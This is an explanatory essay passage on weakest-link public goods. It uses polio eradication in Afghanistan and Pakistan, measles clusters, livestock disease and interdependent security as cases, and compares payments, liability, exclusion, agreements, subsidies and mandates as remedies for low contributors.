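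| People with 3 links who take precautions | Hubs who take precautions | R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.7 |
| 62% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 62% | 47% | 1.2 |
| 62% | 83% | 0.6 |

In the second row, nine people in ten are fully protected, but the remaining tenth, the hubs, have enough links to one another to sustain the disease by themselves.

In the last three rows, hubs have little to lose, and the outcome depends on the rate at which they take precautions. At the rates from Ibuka's game, their precautions slow the disease but do not stop it. At the rate from the health-worker game, the disease dies out. These rates come from very different settings and cannot predict what hubs would do in a real epidemic, but moderate differences in hubs' willingness to protect others could decide whether the epidemic continues.

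## Where has the problem been observed outside models and laboratories?

In a model or an experiment, researchers decide how much each member has to lose. In the field, they can usually see who contributes and where the harm persists, but seldom how much each member has to lose. The same gap in vaccination coverage can appear because parents think the disease is mild, because no health worker came, or because an armed group turned the health worker away.

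### Eradicating a disease

Eradication is the closest real case to a strict minimum rule, because a disease has to disappear from every country at once. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, derives the condition from the basic reproduction number, R0. If a share p of a country's people are immune, an early case infects (1 − p) × R0 others, so the disease dies out there once p reaches p_c = 1 − 1/R0. With N countries, eradication requires:

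min(p_1, p_2, …, p_N) ≥ p_c

For polio, R0 is about 6, so a country can eliminate the virus by vaccinating about 83% of its people (p_c). Eradication requires every country to reach that threshold. If one country stays at 70%, each early case there infects 1.8 others, and the virus survives even if every other country vaccinates everyone. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

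Whether the last country will eliminate a disease depends on what it gains. Barrett distinguishes two situations in *Eradication versus control*. Suppose elimination would cost the last country 30 and save the rest of the world 500. If it would also save the last country 40, that country only needs to know that the others have eliminated the disease. If it would save the last country only 20, the country will stop short unless somebody pays or forces it to continue, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to force it.

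The last country's incentive to vaccinate also weakens as the others succeed. In Barrett's model, a country's risk of infection comes partly from its own unvaccinated people and partly from those abroad. Eliminating the disease elsewhere removes the risk from abroad, so each vaccination at home brings less benefit.

### Smallpox

The last countries with smallpox were poor, but judging by Barrett's figures, they had good reason to eliminate it. India gained about as much from eradication as the United States, which saved roughly $150 million a year on vaccination, while elimination cost India only about $17 million more than it was already spending. India and many other poor countries were weak links because they lacked technical and managerial expertise, which is why their own attempts to eliminate smallpox had failed.

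Free-riding did occur, but among the donors. Money follows the sum rule, since a dollar from Sweden counts as much as a dollar from the United States. International funding for the campaign came to about $100 million in total. Savings of $150 million a year, discounted at 3%, were worth about $5 billion to the United States, so it would have gained 50 times what it spent if it had provided all of that funding itself. Under Olson's theory, we would expect it to have done so. Yet in the first seven years all the donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, and the campaign later met its needs only because Sweden and others contributed more.

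Barrett suggests that the United States hoped others would pay for smallpox eradication and thought that they should. He adds that the gains were spread so thinly across its population that nobody lobbied hard for them. A government can therefore have little motivation to act even when its country has a great deal to gain. His estimates of the worldwide ratio of benefits to costs range from about 90 in the 2003 paper to more than 400 in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), and even the lowest makes low stakes an unlikely explanation for the shortage of money.

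### Polio in 2026

Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only countries where wild poliovirus is still endemic. The table combines counts of paralysed children from Amu TV's *Taliban's ban on door-to-door polio vaccinations linked to surge in cases*, Dawn (2026), and two Xinhua reports, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) and *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026).

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
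|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026, to October | 42 | 6 |

The remaining polio reservoirs have behaved as the minimum rule implies. By late 2023 the core reservoirs appeared to be clear of the virus. By the end of 2024 it had returned to all of them, including Kandahar, Peshawar, Karachi and Quetta, according to *The Glass Mountain* (2025), the Independent Monitoring Board's outside assessment of the eradication programme. About a third of Afghanistan's cases that year and a fifth of Pakistan's were in districts along their shared border. The weakest link has also changed over time. In 2004 Barrett thought it might be the Nigerian state of Kano.

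In southern Afghanistan, the main obstacle seems to be access rather than motivation, as parents there have no obvious reason to fear paralysis less than parents in the east. The Taliban restricted vaccination to mosques and village centres, and the head of the national polio operation told the Board that the government would not permit house-to-house visits. KabulNow (2026) reports that a WHO committee blamed intense transmission in the south on low coverage and too few such visits. In the east, under the same national government, the Board found that local initiatives and close work with provincial authorities had reduced transmission, although KabulNow reports new cases in both regions since October 2025.

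In this case, the authorities may be the least motivated member. The head of the operation said residents of the south opposed even additional vaccination sites, and that sending women to vaccinate there would have "negative consequences". If house-to-house visits would hurt the government politically, its contribution cost is high, whatever parents want. The Afghan health authorities blame the rise in 2026 on refugees returning from Pakistan. Returning families may bring the virus or add unvaccinated children, but either would matter much less in a region with high vaccination coverage.

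Pakistan provides better evidence about parents, because its campaigns record why children go unvaccinated. In February 2026, teams vaccinated more than 44.3 million children and missed about 950,000, for the reasons Dawn lists:

| Reason | Children missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at home | 670,000 | 70% |
| Insecurity, community boycotts or snow | 233,000 | 24% |
| Parents refused | 53,000 | 6% |

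Refusals and cases were also concentrated in different places. Karachi had 58% of the refusals, while the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had five of the country's six cases by early October and 184,000 of the 233,000 children teams could not reach.

These categories overlap, because a parent who wants to avoid an argument can say that a child is out, and a boycott is a collective refusal. Many of the absent children may have been vaccinated elsewhere, since teams also vaccinated 2.5 million children who were visiting other homes. In Bannu, a district of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Dawn's *First polio drive of year witnesses decline in refusal cases in KP* reports 5,851 refusals and 3,567 missed children, so refusal is a serious problem in parts of the province. The same article describes a shortage of female health workers, who can enter homes where male vaccinators cannot.

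Low motivation probably explains some of the refusals. Dawn's *Pakistan, the country that almost ended polio 30 years in a row* quotes an official who says parents often ask "Why just polio?" when children are dying of other diseases. Pakistan's campaigns reach 45 million children and it has had six cases, so those parents are right that polio is a remote danger to their own child. But the danger is remote for nearly every family in Pakistan, so this cannot by itself explain why 98% of refusals come from 30 districts.

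The funding problem has returned as well. The United States has given more than $4.8 billion to polio eradication, but in 2025 its government closed its aid agency and proposed ending a further contribution of nearly $200 million a year. In 2004, Barrett estimated that the country would save about $230 million a year once polio vaccination could stop.

### Measles clusters

Measles is more than twice as infectious as polio by the same measure, so the threshold for herd immunity is about 92% or higher. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) puts measles vaccination among American kindergarten children at 92.4%, close to that threshold, so it matters how the other 7.6% are distributed.

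Suppose R0 is 12, the vaccine works perfectly, and people mix only within their own community. The two populations in the table have the same average coverage.

| Population | Coverage | People infected by an early case |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly vaccinated | 92.4% everywhere | 0.9 |
| Clustered: 96% of children | 95% | 0.6 |
| Clustered: the other 4% | 30% | 8.4 |

An outbreak fades out in the first population but spreads rapidly through the cluster in the second. The high coverage elsewhere does not protect the children in the cluster.

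A single cluster cannot keep measles going for long, however, because survivors are immune and the virus runs out of children to infect. Barrett cites evidence that measles persists only in populations of at least half a million. To last, it has to spread from one cluster to another, and it has now done so in several countries. Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025. A year later the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. The United States had held it for 26 years, according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026).

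According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026), one chain of measles infection in the United States had lasted more than a year. The country had 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by 12 November, and states had reported ten deaths. The loss of status therefore reflects a series of poorly protected communities more than it reflects the single worst one.

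It is harder to say that these communities have the least to lose, because an unvaccinated child who catches measles is at least as likely as any other to become seriously ill, and most of the harm falls inside the cluster. If motivation is the cause, parents in these communities must differ in how they perceive the risk of measles, or in how dangerous or objectionable they think the vaccine is.

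*U.S. loses measles elimination status* (Webster, 2026) identifies Lancaster County as the centre of Pennsylvania's outbreak. A health authority can use this to decide where to send vaccine, but case counts cannot show whether the outbreak centred there because of religious objections, distrust of doctors or a lack of nearby clinics.

### Invasive species and livestock disease

Keeping out a foreign pest protects every region it could later invade, but the region with the least to lose from the pest, or the most expensive border to guard, has the least reason to pay. Burnett models two such regions that do not know each other's costs, and compares their contributions with what would be best for both. This uncertainty can itself lower contributions, as it did in Barbieri and Malueg's work on the strict minimum rule. A border agency may therefore do too little because it is unsure about its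 neighbour, rather than because it is indifferent to the pest.

Research on livestock farming comes closer to measuring individual stakes. *Modelling livestock infectious disease control policy under differing social perspectives* (Hill, Prosser and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that bovine viral diarrhoea costs between nothing and £552 per cow per year. Some of that range may reflect differences between studies, but a farmer losing £552 per cow would have much more reason to control the disease than one losing nothing.

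The same paper simulates a fast-spreading infection, similar to foot-and-mouth disease, using the real locations and herd sizes of 3,784 farms in Cumbria and 5,343 in Devon. A quarter of Cumbria's cattle farms have 25 animals or fewer, and a quarter have 202 or more. Under the model's equations, a farm with 202 cattle is about 2.4 times as likely to catch the infection from a given source as a farm with 25, and about 2.4 times as infectious once infected. Large farms therefore act as hubs and have more reason to vaccinate. Small farms have less reason to vaccinate, but they also do less damage if they don't.

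Hill and colleagues divided the farmers into those who vaccinate in advance, those who vaccinate once an infection comes within a certain distance, and those who never vaccinate. The distance that minimised the total cost to all farms was usually greater than the distance that was best for the average individual, and large outbreaks were more likely when farmers followed their individual interest. But when vaccination was cheap and most farms had already vaccinated, the best distance for the individual was greater than the best distance for farms as a whole.

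Hill and colleagues used a real map and real herds but assigned farmers to the three behavioural groups themselves, so their study shows how non-vaccinators affect their neighbours but not that non-vaccinators have less at stake. Surveys that Hill and colleagues cite link cattle farmers' disease control to time and money, which are contribution costs, but also to knowledge, past experience, advice from vets and lack of trust in other farmers.

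### Interdependent security

A farmer can pay for a fence and still be only partly protected, because a neighbour's cattle may break through it. In 2003 the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this kind of situation under the name interdependent security. Their main example was airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen its bags.

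Suppose an accident would cost each of three members 100. An unprotected member has a 20% chance of causing its own accident and a separate 20% chance of passing one to each of the others. Protection removes only the danger that a member creates itself. Its value to that member is 0.2 × 100 × 0.8^k, where k is the number of other members who remain unprotected, because preventing its own accident gains the member nothing if another member passes one on.

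| Others who remain unprotected | Value of protecting yourself |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0 | 20 |

If protection costs each member 15, nobody will go first, although if all three were already protected, they would stay protected. If the costs are instead 12, 15 and 18, which have the same average, the first member protects itself whatever the others do. That makes protection worthwhile for the second member, and then for the third. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping. Unequal costs help here because one member is willing to start. If the third member's cost were 21, it would never join. The other two would still protect themselves, but each would face a 20% chance of suffering an accident that starts with the third member.

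In interdependent security, a member's precautions are more worthwhile when the other members take precautions too. A member who holds out therefore exposes the others to harm and also gives them less reason to protect themselves. With vaccines that work well, a hold-out mainly exposes others to harm, because getting vaccinated is less worthwhile when other people are vaccinated.

The best-known example is the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. A Scottish court concluded that the suitcase with the bomb had started in Malta and reached the aircraft after two transfers. The case shows that a security gap at one airport can lead to the destruction of another company's aircraft, but not that anyone left the gap because they had little to lose. Many governments now require airlines or airports to screen checked bags, so there is little opportunity to see whether voluntary screening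 by some airlines would have led the rest to screen too.

### Telling low motivation from other causes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many writers described people who ignored safety rules as free-riders. Yong and Choy (2021), in *Noncompliance With Safety Guidelines as a Free-Riding Strategy*, defend that description, partly because younger people expected milder symptoms and so had less reason to be careful. But they also discuss workers who could not afford to stay at home, and people who believed the pandemic was a hoax. Those in the last group benefited from other people's precautions without intending to, since they saw no danger. The review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* likewise warns against using the term indiscriminately.

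The causes should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change:

| Why a person is unprotected | If a health worker comes to the door | If the outbreak grows |
|---|---|---|
| Little to lose | Small increase in uptake | Increase in uptake |
| No access | Large increase | Little change |
| Distrust of the vaccine or its providers | Little change | Little change |

These responses are hard to separate. A growing outbreak usually brings more health workers and publicity, so uptake may rise because people are frightened or because vaccine has arrived. People can also have several reasons at once. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* calls for more house-to-house vaccination and for work to build trust in southern Afghanistan, which suggests that its experts regard both access and acceptance as obstacles there.

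Unless researchers measure what each person has at stake, they cannot tell whether unprotected people had less to lose than their neighbours, or whether more of them would have contributed if everyone had faced the same costs. They can establish that coverage was low where a disease persisted and sometimes, from genetic sequencing, that infections elsewhere came from there. Comparing districts adds to the difficulty, because the people who refuse in a district may not be the ones with the least at stake.

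A family interviewed after an outbreak may also fear the disease more than it did when it refused the vaccine, because it has since seen the disease. Researchers would need to ask about perceived risk before an outbreak, estimate separately how much each household would lose from an infection, and record whether anyone offered it the vaccine. They could then compare households that received the same offer and differed only in the expected loss. Pakistan's campaign records already separate refusals from absences, so adding these questions for a sample of homes would be a practical start.

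## What can a group do about its least motivated members?

A group that knows why a member contributes little can choose a suitable remedy. Money can help someone with a high contribution cost, but not a family that no health worker can reach. Under the minimum rule, the more motivated members have a reason to help, because they cannot make up for the lowest contribution themselves.

### Giving money to the weakest link

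Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) point out in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* that a donor can either contribute to a public good or give the money to someone else, and that the better choice typically depends on the aggregation rule. Under the sum rule, a gift from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, because the recipient contributes more and the donor contributes less by the same amount.

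Simon Vicary showed in 1990 that, under the minimum rule, a gift can raise the weakest member's contribution, and that the donor gains too if the members differ enough (summarised in Caparrós and Finus, 2016, *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*). The case for giving is stronger if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor.

Suppose a rich member has an income of 10 and a poor member has 2. Each member's payoff is their private spending multiplied by the amount of the good, so each would like to spend half of their income on it. The poor member contributes 1 and the rich member matches this, which gives the poor member a payoff of 1 and the rich member 9. If the rich member first gives the poor member 2, the poor member contributes 2, the rich member again matches this, and the amount of the good doubles. The payoffs rise to 4 and 12. With payoffs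 of this form, the donor gains from giving only if the donor's income is more than twice the recipient's.

An unconditional gift would not raise Carl's effort in the earlier example, where Ann has a cost of 0.1, Ben 0.2 and Carl 0.6, and Carl's low effort holds the probability of success at 0.4. Extra income does not change how much effort anyone wants to make in that model, so Carl would keep the money and still stop at 0.51 units. To get more effort from him, Ann and Ben would have to make the payment depend on how much he contributes.

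If Ann and Ben pay him 0.3 for each unit above 0.51, each further unit costs him 0.3 instead of 0.6. He then raises his contribution to 1.20 units, where the probability of success is 0.7. Ann and Ben pay him about 0.21 in total, and the better protection is worth about 0.39 to them after they subtract the cost of their own extra effort. If they paid him 0.3 for every unit, including those he already supplied, they would pay 0.36 and gain almost nothing.

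They also have to split the cost sensibly. If Ann pays 0.2 of each 0.3 and Ben pays 0.1, an extra unit costs each of the three members 0.3 in total, so all three want the same level. Each is then 0.09 better off than before.

### Who will join an agreement to pay?

Caparrós and Finus study whether such an agreement would last. In their model, each member of the group first decides whether to join. Those who join choose the level that maximises their combined payoff, each outsider chooses the level best for itself, and the lowest level chosen applies to everyone. An agreement is stable if no one who joined gains by leaving, assuming the others keep cooperating, and no outsider gains by joining.

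Caparrós and Finus prove that without payments between members, no agreement that raises the good above its non-cooperative level is stable. Any such agreement has to include the least motivated member, who would be better off outside it. If members can pay each other, at least one stable agreement raises the level and makes everyone better off. Their payment scheme gives each member what they would get by leaving, plus a share of what remains.

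The stable agreement may not include everyone, however. The table applies their test to Ann, Ben and Carl.

| | No agreement | All three agree | Only Ann and Carl agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ann's payoff | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Ben's payoff | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Carl's payoff | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The minimum rule prevents Ben from free-riding on Ann's effort, but he can still free-ride on her payments to Carl. Ben does better by leaving Ann to pay, and Ann would do better still (0.51) by leaving Ben to pay. Keeping all three in the agreement would require a combined payoff of 1.04, but the agreement produces only 1.02, so no division of the payments can make it stable. An agreement between Ann and Carl alone is stable and achieves about 96% of the possible gain.

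Whether everyone joins depends on how the costs are distributed. In each row of the next table, the average cost is 0.3 and a full agreement would raise the probability of success to 0.7.

| Costs | Probability without an agreement | Combined gain from a full agreement | Is the full agreement stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.28 | No |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.02, 0.28, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.28 | Yes |

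Caparrós and Finus find that agreements are most stable when one member is much keener than the rest and nobody is much less keen than the others. The keen member cannot rely on anyone else to pay, and no member needs a very large payment. But such a group, for example one with costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, has little to gain from an agreement, because without a very weak member it was already doing fairly well. They connect this to the "paradox of cooperation", an older finding that stable agreements tend to achieve the least.

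The paradox does not always apply. With costs of 0.02, 0.28 and 0.6, the weakest member is as weak as Carl and the gain is just as large, but the agreement is stable because one member has most of the incentive to pay. This remedy therefore best suits a group with one wealthy, highly motivated member.

Payments also create a reason for members to exaggerate their costs, since a higher reported cost brings a larger payment. Ann and Ben therefore need independent evidence of what a unit of effort costs Carl, such as a builder's quote for his stretch of dyke.

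A group that can divide what it produces can reward effort when it shares out the proceeds. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) notes that bargaining over the proceeds could discipline low contributors, but could also discourage effort by making the return uncertain. In the paper's experiment, bargaining improved coordination. The method might suit business partners who share revenue, but it would not work for herd immunity, because a town cannot give less careful residents a smaller share.

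### Making members liable for failure

A group with access to a court could make low contributors pay for the damage. Varian compares two legal rules. Strict liability makes a member pay for the others' losses whenever the system fails, however careful that member was. Under a negligence rule, a member pays for those losses only if their effort fell below a standard the court sets.

Strict liability doesn't work under the minimum rule because it compensates people whose effort the group still needs. Suppose Ann and Carl are the only members, and Carl has to pay Ann 1 if the system fails. Ann receives 1 whether it fails or not, so she makes no effort, and the system always fails. Under the sum rule this need not be a problem, because the member with the lowest cost should do all the work anyway. The court can make that member liable and let the other do nothing.

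Under a negligence rule, the court would set the standard at the best level for Ann and Carl together, which is 1.05 units each. If Carl fell just short of it, he would owe Ann 1 in the 35% of cases where the system fails. He avoids this by meeting the standard. Ann then receives no compensation, so she still has a reason to make an effort. Varian's printed formulas add the liable member's payment where they should subtract it, but the conditions he derives from them are correct.

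The negligence rule and the agreement between Ann and Carl both produce a probability of success of 0.65, but Carl's payoff is 0.02 under the rule and 0.15 under the agreement, compared with 0.09 if neither exists. If Ben were also a member, the standard would rise to 1.20 units, the level at which Carl would rather have no system at all.

Varian adds that a legal standard gives members an obvious level to coordinate on. This could help groups like the one in the Vienna experiment, where players did not know how much was enough. But the court has to know everyone's costs to set the standard and observe each member's effort to enforce it. Effort is easier to observe for dykes, which an inspector can measure, than for influenza, because people who catch it seldom know who infected them.

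### Choosing partners and excluding low contributors

Members may not need a court if they can choose whom they deal with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, tested this with students in Maastricht, who played in groups of 8 or 24 for 30 rounds and chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round. In some groups, everyone had to interact with everyone else, as in Van Huyck's experiment. In others, two players interacted only if both agreed to.

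A player with n_i partners in a group of n earned:

(n_i / (n − 1)) × (20 × lowest effort among the player and their partners − 10 × own effort + 60)

Excluding a low contributor could therefore raise the lowest effort among a player's partners, but having fewer partners reduced the player's earnings.

| Group size | Could players choose partners? | Groups | Average lowest effort | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
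|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 8 | 2.93 | 61% |
| 8 | Yes | 10 | 6.27 | 88% |
| 24 | No | 3 | 1.00 | 48% |
| 24 | Yes | 3 | 5.41 | 78% |

The result for groups of 24 is especially striking because large groups had almost always failed in earlier experiments. There were only three groups with partner choice and three without, but every group with it did far better than any group without it.

Exclusion seems to explain the improvement. In the groups of eight, players almost never excluded someone whose effort had been at least as high as their own (0.6% of cases). The rate was 38.5% when the other person had made less effort than the player and all of the player's other partners. Between 72% and 81% of excluded low contributors then raised their effort. In about half of the exclusions, the player who excluded someone lost money in the short run.

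The exclusions were mostly temporary. Low contributors learned to contribute more, and the others took them back. From the ninth round on, at least 94% of all possible pairs in the groups of eight were interacting, so the groups did not succeed by splitting into small circles of reliable players.

All players in this experiment had the same costs, so raising their effort was in the low contributors' own interest once they could trust the others. The threat of losing partners might also work on some members with higher costs. A unit of the group's lowest effort returns 20, so contributing does not in itself benefit a player whose effort costs more than that per unit. But a player with no partners earns nothing, and full cooperation would leave anyone whose cost is below about 28 with a profit. Players with costs between 20 and about 28 would therefore contribute to keep their partners.

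In Riedl and colleagues' game, players have a reason to forgive because every additional partner is worth something. Ann and Ben would have less reason to take Carl back. Without him, they could reach a probability of 0.8, for payoffs of 0.64 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 and 0.46 if he supplied 1.20 units without asking for payment.

Exclusion also has to be physically possible. On Hirshleifer's island, Ann and Ben can shun Carl, but the sea will still come in over his stretch of coast. A good that the group can exclude people from is not strictly a public good. With an infectious disease, exclusion can backfire if the excluded people mainly meet one another, because the infection may then spread easily among them.

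### Agreements that protect members from each other

Even when members cannot leave or exclude anyone, a group can reduce their fear that somebody else will hold back. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) let players in groups of eight form a voluntary agreement. Players who joined learned how many others had joined, then had to confirm their membership. Each member then proposed an effort, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members, so none could waste effort because another member did less.

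Players proposed an agreement in all 90 possible cases and confirmed it in 80. Everyone joined in 41 of these, and the lowest effort in those cases averaged 5.6 out of 7. Effort had fallen during the first ten rounds, when players could not make agreements. The agreements stopped the decline but did not bring groups to the best outcome. In a riskier version, where a player earned nothing if anyone else chose a lower effort, players rarely confirmed an agreement unless all eight had joined.

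Agreements may be harder to form if they require more of their members. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025) tested institutions meant to increase cooperation and found that they almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve people instead of four. People in larger groups were less willing to be bound by the rules, and those who were willing struggled to reach a unanimous decision. The agreements in Caparrós and colleagues' experiment may have been more attractive because nobody had to do more than they had proposed.

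The same feature limits how much this remedy can help when costs are unequal. Carl would propose 0.51 units, and that would become the level for everyone. Like pledges, the agreement can help a group reach the limit set by its least motivated member, but raising that limit requires payment, pressure or a change in what that member wants.

### Raising perceived risk or lowering the cost of precautions

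For epidemics, Noori and colleagues recommend making the perceived cost of infection more equal. They suggest educating low-risk groups, so that those groups perceive a higher cost, or subsidizing protection. They also recommend vaccinating hubs first.

The 2026 simulations compared equal with unequal infection costs but did not test any of these policies. To turn the unequal population into the equal one, a health authority would have to make low-risk people more worried and high-risk people less worried. An education campaign would presumably aim to worry only the low-risk people, which would raise the average level of worry as well as reduce the inequality. The simulations therefore cannot show how much such a campaign would achieve.

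Honest education can raise perceived risk only among people who underestimate it. If a healthy 20-year-old correctly believes that an infection would be mild, a campaign would have to mislead them to make them more afraid. They may realize they were misled when they or their friends fall ill and recover quickly, and then trust the next campaign less. Noori and colleagues do not distinguish between correcting a mistaken belief and creating one.

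Even a successful campaign becomes less effective as the disease becomes rarer. In the earlier calculation, the break-even infection cost was 2 at a 35% risk of infection. At a 1% risk it would be 70, seven times the highest cost in the simulations. A subsidy of 0.7 covers the net cost of precautions however rare the disease is, so it is better suited to the last stage of eradication.

Subsidies are expensive if everyone who takes precautions receives them. At a risk of 35%, a subsidy of 0.35 would halve the break-even infection cost from 2 to 1, and the share of people who take no precautions would fall from 20% to 10%. But for each additional person who took precautions, eight others would collect the subsidy for precautions they would have taken anyway, so the authority would spend 3.15 per additional person. If it could identify the people who needed persuading, it would spend only 0.35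 on each, but paying only them might encourage others to hold back.

A subsidy should also help if people copy each other. When two neighbours have four contacts each, an infected defector has no reason to copy a healthy cooperator if the infection cost is below 0.82. Giving cooperators 0.41 per game would halve both this threshold and the share of people who never stop defecting.

Noori and colleagues also argue that community programmes work better than "broad, impersonal mandates", based on their simulations with separate networks for disease and cooperation. The simulations support the idea that persuasion works best when it comes from people who share the same risks. But they are not evidence about mandates, which rely on enforcement and would work even if nobody copied anyone.

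### Subsidies, appeals and mandates

The table gives each age group's average loss under these three policies in the earlier influenza example, where vaccinating 30% of the young would eliminate the disease. Vaccination again costs 1, and the elderly pay for the subsidy.

| Policy | Young vaccinated | Elderly vaccinated | Loss per young person | Loss per elderly person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0.6 | 1 |
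| Subsidy of 1 for 30% of the young | 30% | 0% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Appeal that 30% of the young follow | 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mandate for all the young | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

All three policies reduce the combined loss, but only the subsidy and the appeal make both age groups better off on average. The elderly gain from paying for the subsidy because it costs them less than their own vaccinations would. With the appeal, the young people who respond bear the whole cost. Under the mandate, more than three times as many young people get vaccinated as necessary, and the young end up worse off than with no policy.

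An appeal to protect others can be true even for people who have very little to lose themselves. A young nurse may be right that influenza is unlikely to harm her but not know that she could infect her patients without feeling ill. The experiments on vaccination suggest that many people would respond to such an appeal, and that more would if they shared in the group's success. Because some people may still refuse, a health authority can rely on appeals only when the public good doesn't require everyone to contribute.

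A mandate wastes much less under a strict minimum rule. If patients are safe only when all ten workers on a ward get vaccinated, every vaccination is necessary, and an appeal to get vaccinated fails if one worker refuses. Payments could also work, but the last worker to agree could demand a very high price. A mandate avoids that bargaining, and the hospital can still compensate workers for their time and any side effects.

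But mandates need an authority that can enforce them. Caparrós and colleagues note that compulsory policies may be impossible or politically unacceptable, that sanctions between countries often lack credibility, and that orders from above may demotivate a firm's workers. No world government can order a country to eliminate polio, so other countries have to rely on money, persuasion and practical help.

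### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Why the member contributes little | Remedy most likely to help | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| High contribution cost | Payment for extra effort, or doing the work for them | Warnings about the risk |
| Correctly believes they have little to lose | Payment, an appeal to protect others, or an enforced standard | Information about their own risk |
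| Underestimates their own risk | Accurate information | Pledges |
| Fears that others will hold back | Pledges, a binding agreement or choice of partners | An unconditional gift |
| Cannot get access | Bringing the service to them | Appeals and fines |
| Distrusts the provider | Providers they already trust | Exaggerated warnings |

Some remedies address more than one cause of low effort. Raising the bonus in the experiment by Brandts and colleagues made effort more profitable for high-cost players and gave everyone more reason to expect effort from the others. Most groups still fell well short of the best outcome, so a group whose members are poorly motivated and also afraid of being let down may need both a payment and an agreement.

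Recorded refusals explained only a small share of the children missed in Pakistan's polio campaign, so the cause that attracts the most attention may not be the most common one. Payments or penalties for parents would do little for children in places that vaccinators could not enter. Improving access first would reach many of those children and show more clearly which parents still refuse the vaccine when offered it.
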